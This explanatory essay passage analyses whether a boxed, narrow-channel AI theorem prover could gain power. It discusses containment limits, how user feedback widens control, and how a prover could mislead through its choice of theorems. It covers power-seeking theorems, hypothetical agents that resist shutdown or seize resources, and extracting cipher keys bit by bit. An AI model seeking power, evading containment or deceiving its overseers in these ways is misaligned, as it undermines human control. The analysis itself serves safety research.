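A system can send many different messages that all have the same effect. A measure called *empowerment* deals with this by counting distinguishable results. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register some steps later. In symbols, it is

max *I*(*A*; *S*)

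where *A* is a sequence of actions, *S* is the later sensor reading, and *I*, the mutual information, is the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Empowerment therefore describes what the agent *could* affect, whatever it actually does.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two simplest cases of empowerment. If an agent's actions change nothing, its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably produce any of *N* distinguishable states, its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, so a robot that can reach any of eight rooms and tell them apart has three bits. Turning a page with the left or right hand counts as one result if the agent registers only which page is open.

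Klyubin and his co-authors deliberately leave out effects that the agent can't sense. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any consequence, this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the neuron fire. This suits their study of how sensors and limbs evolve, but it would be a bad way to assess the Moon computer. If the computer never hears what happens after it answers, its empowerment is zero by this definition, even if its answer starts a war. To assess its danger to others, we have to measure its effects on the world instead of on its own sensors.

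*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version of empowerment that covers a series of actions. The paper is about a person assisted by a robot, but the mathematics applies to any agent. An agent that acts *T* times, with |*A*| actions to choose from each time, has an empowerment of at most *T* × log<sub>2</sub> |*A*| bits. Repeated answers add up in the same way.

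They then compare empowerment with the probability that the agent would attain each of a set of goals if it tried. An agent needs high empowerment to reliably attain many different goals, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that it can attain any of them. A computer that controls a thousand lamps in an empty room has a thousand bits of influence, but it can only affect the lamps. Influence over relevant things can also be useless, for example when someone has rewired a control panel so that every button produces the wrong result. In simulations of random environments, the two measures were correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

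Power here means the ability to attain outcomes, so the number of bits a system can send gives only an upper limit on how many different outcomes it could bring about at will. Suppose 1,024 outcomes are mutually exclusive. A one-bit channel allows two possible messages, and after either one, the probabilities of these outcomes add up to at most 1. If the system tries for each outcome once, in separate trials, it will therefore succeed on average at most twice in 1,024 attempts. A system that controls only a weapon's trigger could do terrible harm, but its power is narrow unless the threat of firing makes people do other things.

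### Information coming back

The Moon computer also has a problem with its inputs. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a limit on what a controller can achieve with the information it receives. They measure uncertainty about a system's state by its *entropy*, in bits, and treat the ability to reduce entropy as a precondition of control, though not the whole of it. Their main result is

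Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> ≤ Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> + *I*(*X*; *C*)

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a controller can achieve when it observes the system. The first term on the right is the most it could achieve without observing anything, and the second is the information it gathers. Each bit of information the controller gathers therefore lets it reduce entropy by at most one additional bit.

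Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. The controller can flip the switch or leave it alone, but neither choice makes the final position any more certain if it can't see the switch. Seeing the switch gives it one bit of information, which is enough to set the switch to 0 every time.

The limit restricts a controller more when its surroundings are chaotic. A pinball player, for example, has to watch the ball because small errors in predicting its path grow quickly. If errors double at every step and the controller can make only small corrections, it must receive at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

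Some actions need no such information. Pressing a reset button puts a machine in the same state regardless of its previous one, and opening a dam floods the valley whatever the inhabitants are doing. Touchette and Lloyd account for such actions in the term for control without observation. An isolated system may therefore be poor at delicate, long-running projects but still able to cause crude damage if someone gives it access to an action of this kind.

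An oracle's users may also supply the missing feedback without meaning to. A user who asks "Your last plan failed at the third step, so what should we do now?" is telling the oracle the result of its previous answer. A long conversation gives the oracle both more output and more observation, so it allows much more control than the same number of unrelated questions. The theorem doesn't quantify the difference. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer treatment of the same theory, leaves controllers with memory and learning to future work.

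### What the computability theorem proves

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) appear to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that limits on computation make containment impossible in principle. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and input.

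Suppose a perfect harm-checker could examine any program and its input and report correctly whether running it would harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm exactly when *T* stops, so the harm-checker could be used to tell whether *T* stops. No program can do that in every case, so no perfect harm-checker can exist.

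The proof is sound, but it rules out only a general method for checking every program. It doesn't show that any particular program is dangerous, or even that its safety is hard to establish. Engineers already prove safety properties of restricted kinds of software, such as the programs that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these techniques can't handle a superintelligence that runs arbitrary programs and takes the state of the world as its input. That is a reasonable doubt about checking the program, but the owners of a low-bandwidth oracle could examine its 1,024 permitted answers instead. Predicting the consequences of each answer might be very hard, though for reasons unrelated to the halting problem.

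The theorem is even less relevant to a disconnected machine, because the proof assumes the ability to do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues give their program an explicit operation called HarmHumans(). They also rely on *T* being harmless to run by itself, since a Turing machine, the idealised computer of the theory, "is isolated from the external world". The proof fails without the harmful operation, because a checker that always reports "no harm" is correct about any machine that has no means of hurting anyone.

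Under the theorem's definition of containment, a strategy must block the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. Permanently locking the machine away fails this test because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem therefore concerns the difficulty of getting all of a superintelligence's safe benefits and none of its harm. It does not establish how much influence a machine could gain through one narrow channel.

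### A Moon computer with a factory

So far the radio link has been the machine's only means of acting. If it also controlled robots, a power supply and a stock of raw materials, restricting its messages to Earth would no longer limit what it could do on the Moon.

NASA studied such an installation in the summer of 1980. The resulting report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a "seed" factory of 100 tons, very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. The factory would take a year to unpack itself into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots would bring in lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other machines would make and assemble parts under a roof of solar cells. The factory would draw about 1.7 megawatts and produce its own mass in components every working year, enough for a complete copy.

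The copied factories would also build copies. The study counts each working year as two calendar years and gives two growth rates, one for factories that work separately and one for factories that help build one another's copies.

| Working years | Factories, working separately | Factories, cooperating | Yearly output if cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 tons |
| 5 | 16 | 83 | 8,300 tons |
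| 10 | 512 | 12,367 | about 1.2 million tons |

For comparison, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports an earlier NASA working group's estimate that a 100-ton payload unable to copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells.

Freitas and Gilbreath call their component figures "only crude estimates" and present the design as a proof of principle. Nobody has built such a factory. Still, the study shows how a factory could make one computer more powerful than another that is equally remote. The sealed computer can only ever act through its radio link, while the one with a factory could make new peripherals by itself. The study's list of possible products includes rocket fuel and launchers that throw material into orbit, so that computer might eventually build its own way of reaching Earth.

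An isolated system would need more than intelligence to become self-sufficient. The study divides self-sufficiency into three kinds of *closure*. The factory must process all the matter, generate all the energy and handle all the information needed to copy itself. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable for particular production tasks. Earth would supply the rest as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

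At those rates, each new 100-ton factory would need between 4 and 10 tons of imports. The factory could get most of its materials by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product. Getting the last few per cent locally as well would raise that to 45 kilograms for the simplest design considered and nearly 3,000 for one that used the full range of industrial elements. Until a factory could do without imports, people on Earth could halt its growth by stopping the shipments.

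## What could a superhuman theorem prover change?

Alice's final proposal is to accept only proofs of mathematical statements from the Moon computer and have a second machine check them, so that nobody has to trust the computer. This works because a machine can check a proof by routine steps if it is written out in full, even though finding the proof can take centuries.

### How a checker replaces trust

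A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact symbolic language. Each statement must either be an axiom or follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. A *proof checker* is a program that verifies this line by line, which requires no understanding of why the proof works. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

As a small example, the factorization 83 × 97 proves that 8,051 isn't prime. Anyone can check the multiplication, and the proof is equally convincing whether the factors came from a trusted source, an untrusted one or a random guess.

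A checked proof deserves this trust on two conditions. First, the checker must be *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something that doesn't follow from the axioms. A programming error could make it unsound, and a hostile superhuman prover might be good at finding such errors. Engineers therefore keep the core of a checker small enough for people to inspect, or run the same proof through several checkers written by different people. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that one of Anthropic's proofs from November 2026 passed three independent checkers. A bad proof would have passed only if each checker had an error that let it through. Second, the proof must be complete. Lean lets an author leave a gap by writing "sorry", so readers have to make sure that no gaps remain.

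The formal statement must also match what people meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs like 11 and 13 that differ by two. They ask the prover to show that, for any number, there are two larger primes at most two apart. If they forget to require that the primes be different, the prover can use the same prime twice, and the checker will rightly accept the proof. But it shows only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid already knew.

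A subtler mismatch can arise between a Lean proof and the paper published with it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released one of the year's most famous AI results, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The release included a paper and a Lean proof. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't correspond, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* recounts. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the result stands, but Lean has checked a different proof from the one in the paper.

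### "Now useless"

In Alice's design, people choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms for mathematics. The computer writes a proof, which nobody ever reads. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the checker.

As the previous section showed, a single bit can at most double the chance of any outcome. This bit gives the computer even less freedom, because it can't obtain a 1 for a statement that has no proof. It can only withhold a proof that it has found. Bob agrees that the complete system might actually work, but says that it is unfortunately "now useless".

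Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world. She replies that the box might take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years, and he accepts that certain fields would be decades ahead. But he thinks his own field, the theory of AI safety, which he works on at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have gained a week or a month. Researchers there spend most of their time working out what to prove, and almost never reach a point where they have an exact statement and only need to know whether it is provable.

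Bob's word "useless" assumes a very high standard, the *pivotal act*. In this literature, that means an action large enough to change humanity's prospects with advanced AI, usually by stopping anyone else from building a hostile superintelligence. The usual example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI developers depend on. People use it to convey how much power is required, and they consider it a slight overestimate. The discovery of penicillin would also be useless by this standard. A machine could fall far short of a pivotal act and still make its owner rich or help win a war.

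Bob's claim that choosing theorems is the bottleneck also holds better in a young subject, where researchers are still working out the definitions, than in circuit design. An engineer who designs a multiplication circuit already knows exactly what to prove, which is that the circuit gives the right product for every pair of inputs.

Alice finally proposes letting the machine suggest theorems as well, for instance by showing the researchers the outline of a new kind of AI system. Bob objects that this gives it a rich output channel again, because its choice of theorems carries information even if every proof is sound. The checker can certify that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that it is wise to build on it. A machine could propose an AI design, prove something true and reassuring about it, and leave out the property that makes it dangerous.

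### A secret factor in seven answers

A user can get a whole solution from a one-bit prover by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. This answers a critic whose complaint is similar to Bob's, that learning a machine with certain properties can exist doesn't tell the user how to build it.

Take 8,051 again, and suppose its factors are unknown. A number that isn't prime has a divisor above 1 that is no larger than its square root, which is a little under 90 here, so the smallest such divisor lies between 2 and 89. The owner of the box can find it by repeatedly asking whether there is a divisor from 2 up to some number *m*, choosing *m* each time to halve the remaining range.

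| Is there a divisor from 2 up to … | Answer | Smallest divisor lies in | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45? | no | 46–89 | 44 |
| 67? | no | 68–89 | 22 |
| 78? | no | 79–89 | 11 |
| 84? | yes | 79–84 | 6 |
| 81? | no | 82–84 | 3 |
| 83? | yes | 82–83 | 2 |
| 82? | no | 83 | 1 |

Seven yes-or-no answers identify the factor 83, and dividing the original number by 83 gives 97. The box can prove a "no" as well as a "yes". To prove that no prime factor is 45 or less, it gives the checker the complete list of prime factors. The checker confirms the answer and still releases only that one bit.

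This method is slow for small numbers, but it scales extremely well because each answer halves the candidates. A 2,048-bit number has more than 600 decimal digits. Its smallest prime factor has at most 1,024 bits, so about 1,024 answers are enough to find it. Trying the possible divisors one at a time could take around 2<sup>1024</sup> steps.

Numbers of this size protect real secrets. In the RSA encryption system, a user multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product as a key. Anyone can use the key to encrypt a message, but reading it requires the primes. Anyone who can factor the product can read messages sent to the user and forge the user's signature.

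Arithmetic determines all of these answers, so the box's only freedom is to withhold one. The owner learns almost nothing from any single answer but can combine them to get someone else's private key. Alice's restrictions protect people from the computer's aims, but not from its owner's.

### Why short proofs contain other problems

Factoring is one case of a general result about proofs. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether a number has a divisor from 2 up to *m*, where the evidence is the divisor. Another is whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols, where the evidence is the proof itself.

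The question about proofs is also *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every question in NP. To see why, take some other question in the class, such as whether a school can fit its lessons into a week without a clash. If a timetable exists, there is a fairly short formal proof that it does: write down the timetable and check each lesson. If no timetable exists, a sound system contains no such proof. Anyone who can tell which statements have short proofs can therefore tell which schools have timetables. (Speed here means how the running time grows with *n* itself, not with the number of digits in *n*.)

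Kurt Gödel asked nearly the same question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, before anyone had defined NP. He considered a machine that decides whether a formula has a proof of length *n*, and asked how quickly its work must grow as *n* increases. If the work grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*<sup>2</sup>, he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' thinking on yes-or-no questions.

A prover that always finds a proof of at most *n* symbols if there is one, about as fast as Gödel imagined, would let its owner attack far more than RSA. The owner could ask whether some key beginning with 0 turns an intercepted message into readable text, then work out each remaining digit in the same way. This would work against nearly every cipher in ordinary use, because these ciphers rely on keys that are hard to find but easy to test. It would fail against a *one-time pad*, where a random key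 as long as the message makes every possible text equally plausible. The owner could also search for flaws in software, or for computer chip designs that meet a specification.

Defenders of boxed provers want to go further and obtain designs for machines that could carry out a pivotal act. The owner could ask for the shortest design that meets a specification, and for the alphabetically first if several are equally short, so that the prover has no choice about which design to hand over. The owner must then check that no design ranked ahead of it meets the specification, and such a claim doesn't always have a short proof. The owner could instead use an *interactive proof*, in which the checker asks the prover random follow-up questions and a lying prover will almost certainly be caught. Computer scientists have shown that a checker with modest computing power can use this method to verify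 the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation would take.

Writing the specification is the harder task. Chemistry and physics follow mathematical laws, so it may be possible to describe a molecular factory formally, but writing that description might take most of the work of inventing the factory. A prover could also withhold some answers to steer its owner's later questions. The owner could prevent this by fixing all the questions in advance, but then couldn't react to the answers. A design can still do harm that the specification doesn't rule out, even if the prover didn't choose it maliciously. Even defenders of the scheme think the owner could gain money and power by breaking ciphers and finding software flaws, though they don't think this would amount to a pivotal act.

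### Why a brilliant mathematician is not a perfect prover

A prover that is better than every human mathematician might not have this ability. The perfect prover finds every short proof, including proofs that amount to naming one arbitrary number out of 2<sup>1024</sup>. Mathematicians find proofs by noticing structure, but a program that generates RSA keys picks its primes at random, which leaves as little structure as possible to notice. A superhuman mathematician might do no better at breaking a particular key than anyone else with the same algorithms and computers.

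Most computer scientists also believe that *P* ≠ *NP*, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question in NP in time that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. If they are right, nobody can build the perfect, fast prover, however intelligent the builder or the machine. AI models may help to settle whether *P* ≠ *NP*. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of this conjecture that had been open since 1979. Root.cz reports that the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of *P* ≠ *NP* may not be far off.

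Another claimed result points the other way, though the two are compatible. In October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain NP-complete problems must be. If the disproof is correct, these problems are easier than almost everyone thought, but they could still be much too hard to solve in practice.

A superhuman theorem prover would threaten cryptography more if it found a new method than if it attacked keys one by one. Once a fast factoring algorithm is found, anyone who has it can use it on every key that relies on factoring being hard. Such an algorithm could exist even if P ≠ NP, because nobody has shown factoring to be NP-complete. Shor's algorithm already factors large numbers quickly, but it needs a much larger quantum computer than anyone has built.

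Some leading mathematicians take this possibility seriously. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, estimates that breaking public-key cryptography is no harder mathematically than resolving the Riemann hypothesis, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*, which relays an article from The Times. Alice's example had by then become topical because an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, had reportedly proved the hypothesis with the company's Claude model. Scholze's comparison is informed guesswork, and it leaves out that mathematicians had good reasons to expect the Riemann hypothesis to be true, while a fast factoring method for ordinary computers may not exist.

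### What AI mathematics had achieved by late 2026

The largest body of evidence came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the release. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27 per cent. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech et al. very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000.

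Computers had checked complete Lean proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results. The share of manuscripts was lower, at 162 out of 722, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026). The counts differ because many groups contain companion papers and alternative proofs. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

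Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one argument had a sign error and two other papers relied on it. It corrected fourteen more. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts close to his specialty, number theory. He found seven relevant, and Lean had verified only one. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. These are spot checks and forecasts, so they don't give a count of confirmed results.

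Experts have gone further in checking a result that OpenAI announced separately on 26 October. Physicists describe three of the four known forces with Yang–Mills theory, and part of one million-dollar Millennium Prize problem is to prove that the theory is mathematically well defined. On 10 November, five physicists whom OpenAI had convened said they were satisfied that its model had proved this part. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they compared the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines of code, with the problem as mathematicians state it. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page ordinary-language proof, which OpenAI had not released.

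The committee closely followed the logic of Alice's checker by judging the statement and leaving the proof to the machine. The result also supports Bob's complaint. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, calls the proof a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments.

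Other results might have more practical use. On 24 November OpenAI published what it says is the fastest possible way, in theory, to multiply large matrices, which makes up much of the work of training AI models. It also claimed an improvement on the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that phones, radar and medical scanners all rely on. The old method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* data points and the new one about *n* √(log *n*). For a million points, the first formula gives only about 4.5 times as many steps as the second, so the advantage disappears if each step of the new method takes five times as long. Root.cz says the usefulness of both results will depend on how efficiently they run on real hardware.

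### Specialised provers or general-purpose models?

The systems behind the 2026 results don't appear to be specialised theorem provers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model", which the company is also testing on other sciences and intends to release. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent produced almost all of these results from a single prompt.

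Earlier results came from similar models. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that the solutions came from a version of Astra, which OpenAI called its "next major model" and later sold as a general product. OpenAI's staff helped to write the papers and translate the proofs into Lean. Anthropic's results came from research versions of Claude, which is also a general-purpose model. OpenAI hasn't named its October model or fully described how it built the model, which quite possibly had some special training in mathematics. Still, the evidence suggests that these results came from general-purpose models with a proof checker attached.

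*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues) explains the appeal of combining language models with a proof checker. Language models reason increasingly well about mathematics but make too many mistakes for researchers to rely on them. If a model writes its proof in Lean, Lean's checker can catch the mistakes.

The checker makes the proof trustworthy, but the model that wrote it can still write programs and persuasive prose. Its operators therefore have to limit its access and permissions as they would for any other general-purpose model.

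The channel is also much wider than Alice's, because OpenAI released hundreds of papers of prose that people will read for ideas. The model may even have chosen some of the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to choose problems, which Bob thought a prover couldn't do and would be useless without. It has also gained the kind of influence that worried him.

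### What happened to encryption

A theorem can give someone power over other people most directly in cryptography, where 2026 brought both false alarms and a real warning. In the last two weeks of November, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers, but the publicly known results were more modest. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), an Anthropic engineer had used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number, but Claude's role was to coordinate the computers, and the algorithm was not new. A number that long has about 900 bits, far fewer than the 2,048 in the earlier example. Researchers at Google DeepMind had also reported that AI agents under human supervision found two weaknesses in RSA systems with 1,024-bit keys.

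On 30 November Anthropic published the results behind some of the rumours, which did not concern RSA. One of its four papers describes how a quantum computer could attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new standards that governments and companies are adopting because they should withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that an independent panel saw the work before publication and judged the attack completely impractical, because it would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations even against the weakest version of the standards. The panel found no new attack by conventional computers. The other three papers support the security of this kind of encryption.

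The panel called its statement an initial assessment. Lean had confirmed that Anthropic's proofs follow from the formal statements, but only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient but doesn't know whether they can ever make it practical.

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of sensitive government systems to immediately speed up their move to newer encryption. Its reason was that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official wouldn't name the companies, and the NSA didn't say which algorithms were affected. In a joint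 statement with two other government bodies, the agency said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use.

Outsiders can't judge how serious the undisclosed findings are, but the warning is the clearest practical consequence of AI mathematics so far, since a government is asking organisations to replace equipment and software because of what AI companies found. The models didn't need goals of their own or access to the systems at risk to have this effect.

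Such a discovery first gives power to those who know about it while others still rely on the broken system. The Oxford mathematician Marcus du Sautoy observed that someone who had broken a common cipher would do best to keep quiet and use it. In this case, the companies told the government. Before the warning, Buzzard suspected that AI companies were hiding such results or selling them to governments, because cryptography was conspicuously missing from their publications. He offered no direct evidence, and the NSA describes responsible disclosure, but in both accounts very few people knew about the results.

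Defenders can take much of that power away by changing their encryption. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) describes the agency's advice to build systems with "cryptographic agility", so that their owners can quickly replace an algorithm if it proves weak. But some equipment has built-in encryption that can't be changed during its working life. The NSA also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and upgrading the encryption won't protect the data they have already copied.

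## Would a domain-limited system seek power outside its domain?

When a prover breaks a cipher, only its owners gain power. But a prover that could act for itself might have a reason to seek power, because more resources would help it find proofs. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example that he credits to Marvin Minsky. An AI agent whose only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the entire Earth into computers, because more computing power makes success more likely. The agent may correctly predict that people would disapprove, but this doesn't stop it because its goal doesn't include their approval.

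Turner uses the example to illustrate *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that gaining power and resources is the best way to pursue most objectives. But Minsky's agent is very different from the prover in Alice's box. Its objective is to make a proof more likely by any means, whereas an ordinary search program only picks the next step to try. It also has a model of the world that includes factories, electricity and people, and it can take actions that affect them.

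### Which systems could seek power?

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI concerns systems with three properties, which roughly match these assumptions. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power when done very well, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It does *agentic planning* if it makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. It has *strategic awareness* if that model is good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith suggests testing for strategic awareness by asking whether the system could say, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

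| What Minsky's agent needs | Carlsmith's term | Does a pure proof-search program have it? |
|---|---|---|
| An objective that it plans to achieve | Agentic planning | Perhaps, but only within the search |
| A model of computers, factories and people | Strategic awareness | No |
| The skill to outdo people at getting hold of them | Advanced capability | No, though its proofs may help people who have that skill |
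| Actions that reach them | None: this is access | Only if someone connects it |

Game-playing programs show that a system can plan without any awareness of the wider world. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as an agentic planner, along with MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. But AlphaGo has no strategic awareness, because its models cover only the Go board and can't represent the possibility that someone might unplug it.

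Domain-limited systems can still seek resources inside their domain. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders also locked away ramps they had no use for, so that the seekers couldn't climb over the hiders' walls.

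The agents may have learned this by trial and error, with little understanding of why it worked. So a system doesn't need strategic awareness to acquire resources. If a learning program could order more memory by sending a certain command, and its rewards rose whenever it happened to send it, it might learn to order memory without any idea of what a supplier is. It could hardly learn to take over the world this way, because it can't practise a takeover thousands of times, and people would notice the early attempts.

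Carlsmith accepts that a system with all three properties might still not seek power, for example because it was trained never to consider such plans. He thinks this would be "a delicate dance", since the system would have to keep ignoring something it could easily notice. This difficulty doesn't arise for a Go program, because it can't represent plans that involve power over people.

### Power inside a proof

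Turner and several colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in 2021. They define an agent's power, which they write as POWER, as its average ability to achieve a range of goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out the definition. The agent moves between *states*, and a *reward function* *R* gives each state a number. Let *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) be the largest total reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards, when each step's reward counts γ times as much as the step before, with γ between 0 and 1. Then

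POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The average is over the possible reward functions, each weighted by its probability. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

Suppose each state is a partial proof, and the agent can finish the proof in any of *k* ways by taking one more step. It then stays at the finished proof and collects that proof's reward at every later step. Each finished proof has a random reward, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent picks the proof with the highest reward, so its POWER is the average value of the largest of *k* such random numbers, which is *k* / (*k* + 1).

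| State | Arguments within reach | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to one line of attack | 1 | 1/2 |
| Has proved a versatile lemma | 3 | 3/4 |
| Has rented more computers | 9 | 9/10 |

If the only states are partial proofs, the last row doesn't exist, and seeking power means proving the lemma before choosing a strategy, which a sensible mathematician might do anyway. Once renting computers is an available action, the same formula favours a state that involves a change in the outside world, even though the prover's skill at mathematics hasn't changed.

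The average also may not hold for a particular prover, which has one specific reward function rather than a random one. If the prover can already finish the proof it is rewarded for in a single step, renting computers only delays its reward. It gains from acquiring extra resources only when the problem is hard and the resources would help solve it.

POWER also differs from power as defined at the start, because gaining it doesn't have to involve overcoming anyone's resistance. A prover that rents computers at the market price gains POWER, and their owner may be glad to rent them out. Minsky's agent comes into conflict with people because it seeks everything they have.

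### What the theorems leave open

Turner and his colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, an agent does at least as well in a state with more options. They define "most" by counting the ways the same rewards can be shuffled among the states. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being shut down. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, a perfect planner whose total reward depends mainly on its final state avoids shutdown.

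Thorstad objects that such counts depend on how the modeller describes the world. He imagines adding a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave once it enters. In each of these states, the agent might do nothing but count sheep. If we add twelve Dreamland states to the four in the example, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three-quarters of the arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland.

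If a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland's states as much alike, the counting argument no longer tells us what it would do, and we have to ask what it actually values. If it would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless. For a theorem prover, the result depends on which states the modeller lists. If the list has thousands of states of the world and three partial proofs, most objectives lead outside its domain, but listing thousands of partial proofs reverses the result.

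Thorstad also distinguishes between power being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that AI agents lack such scruples, which the theorems don't take into account.

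This is a good objection to applying the theorems to every advanced AI, but it is weaker against a prover, whose developers may never have given it any values besides finding proofs. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) that fits this case better. They divide the universe into regions and suppose that an agent doesn't care what happens in one of them. If the agent can extract more resources there than it invests, and use them to do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy will exploit the region. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. But a pure prover is indifferent to nearly everything, so in this model the rest of the world is safe from it only because it can't extract anything.

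*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. Tarsney doesn't assume that each state has a reward, and he measures power by the range of probabilities over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option allows everything that another does and something more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it. But real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents will choose when we know nothing about their goals.

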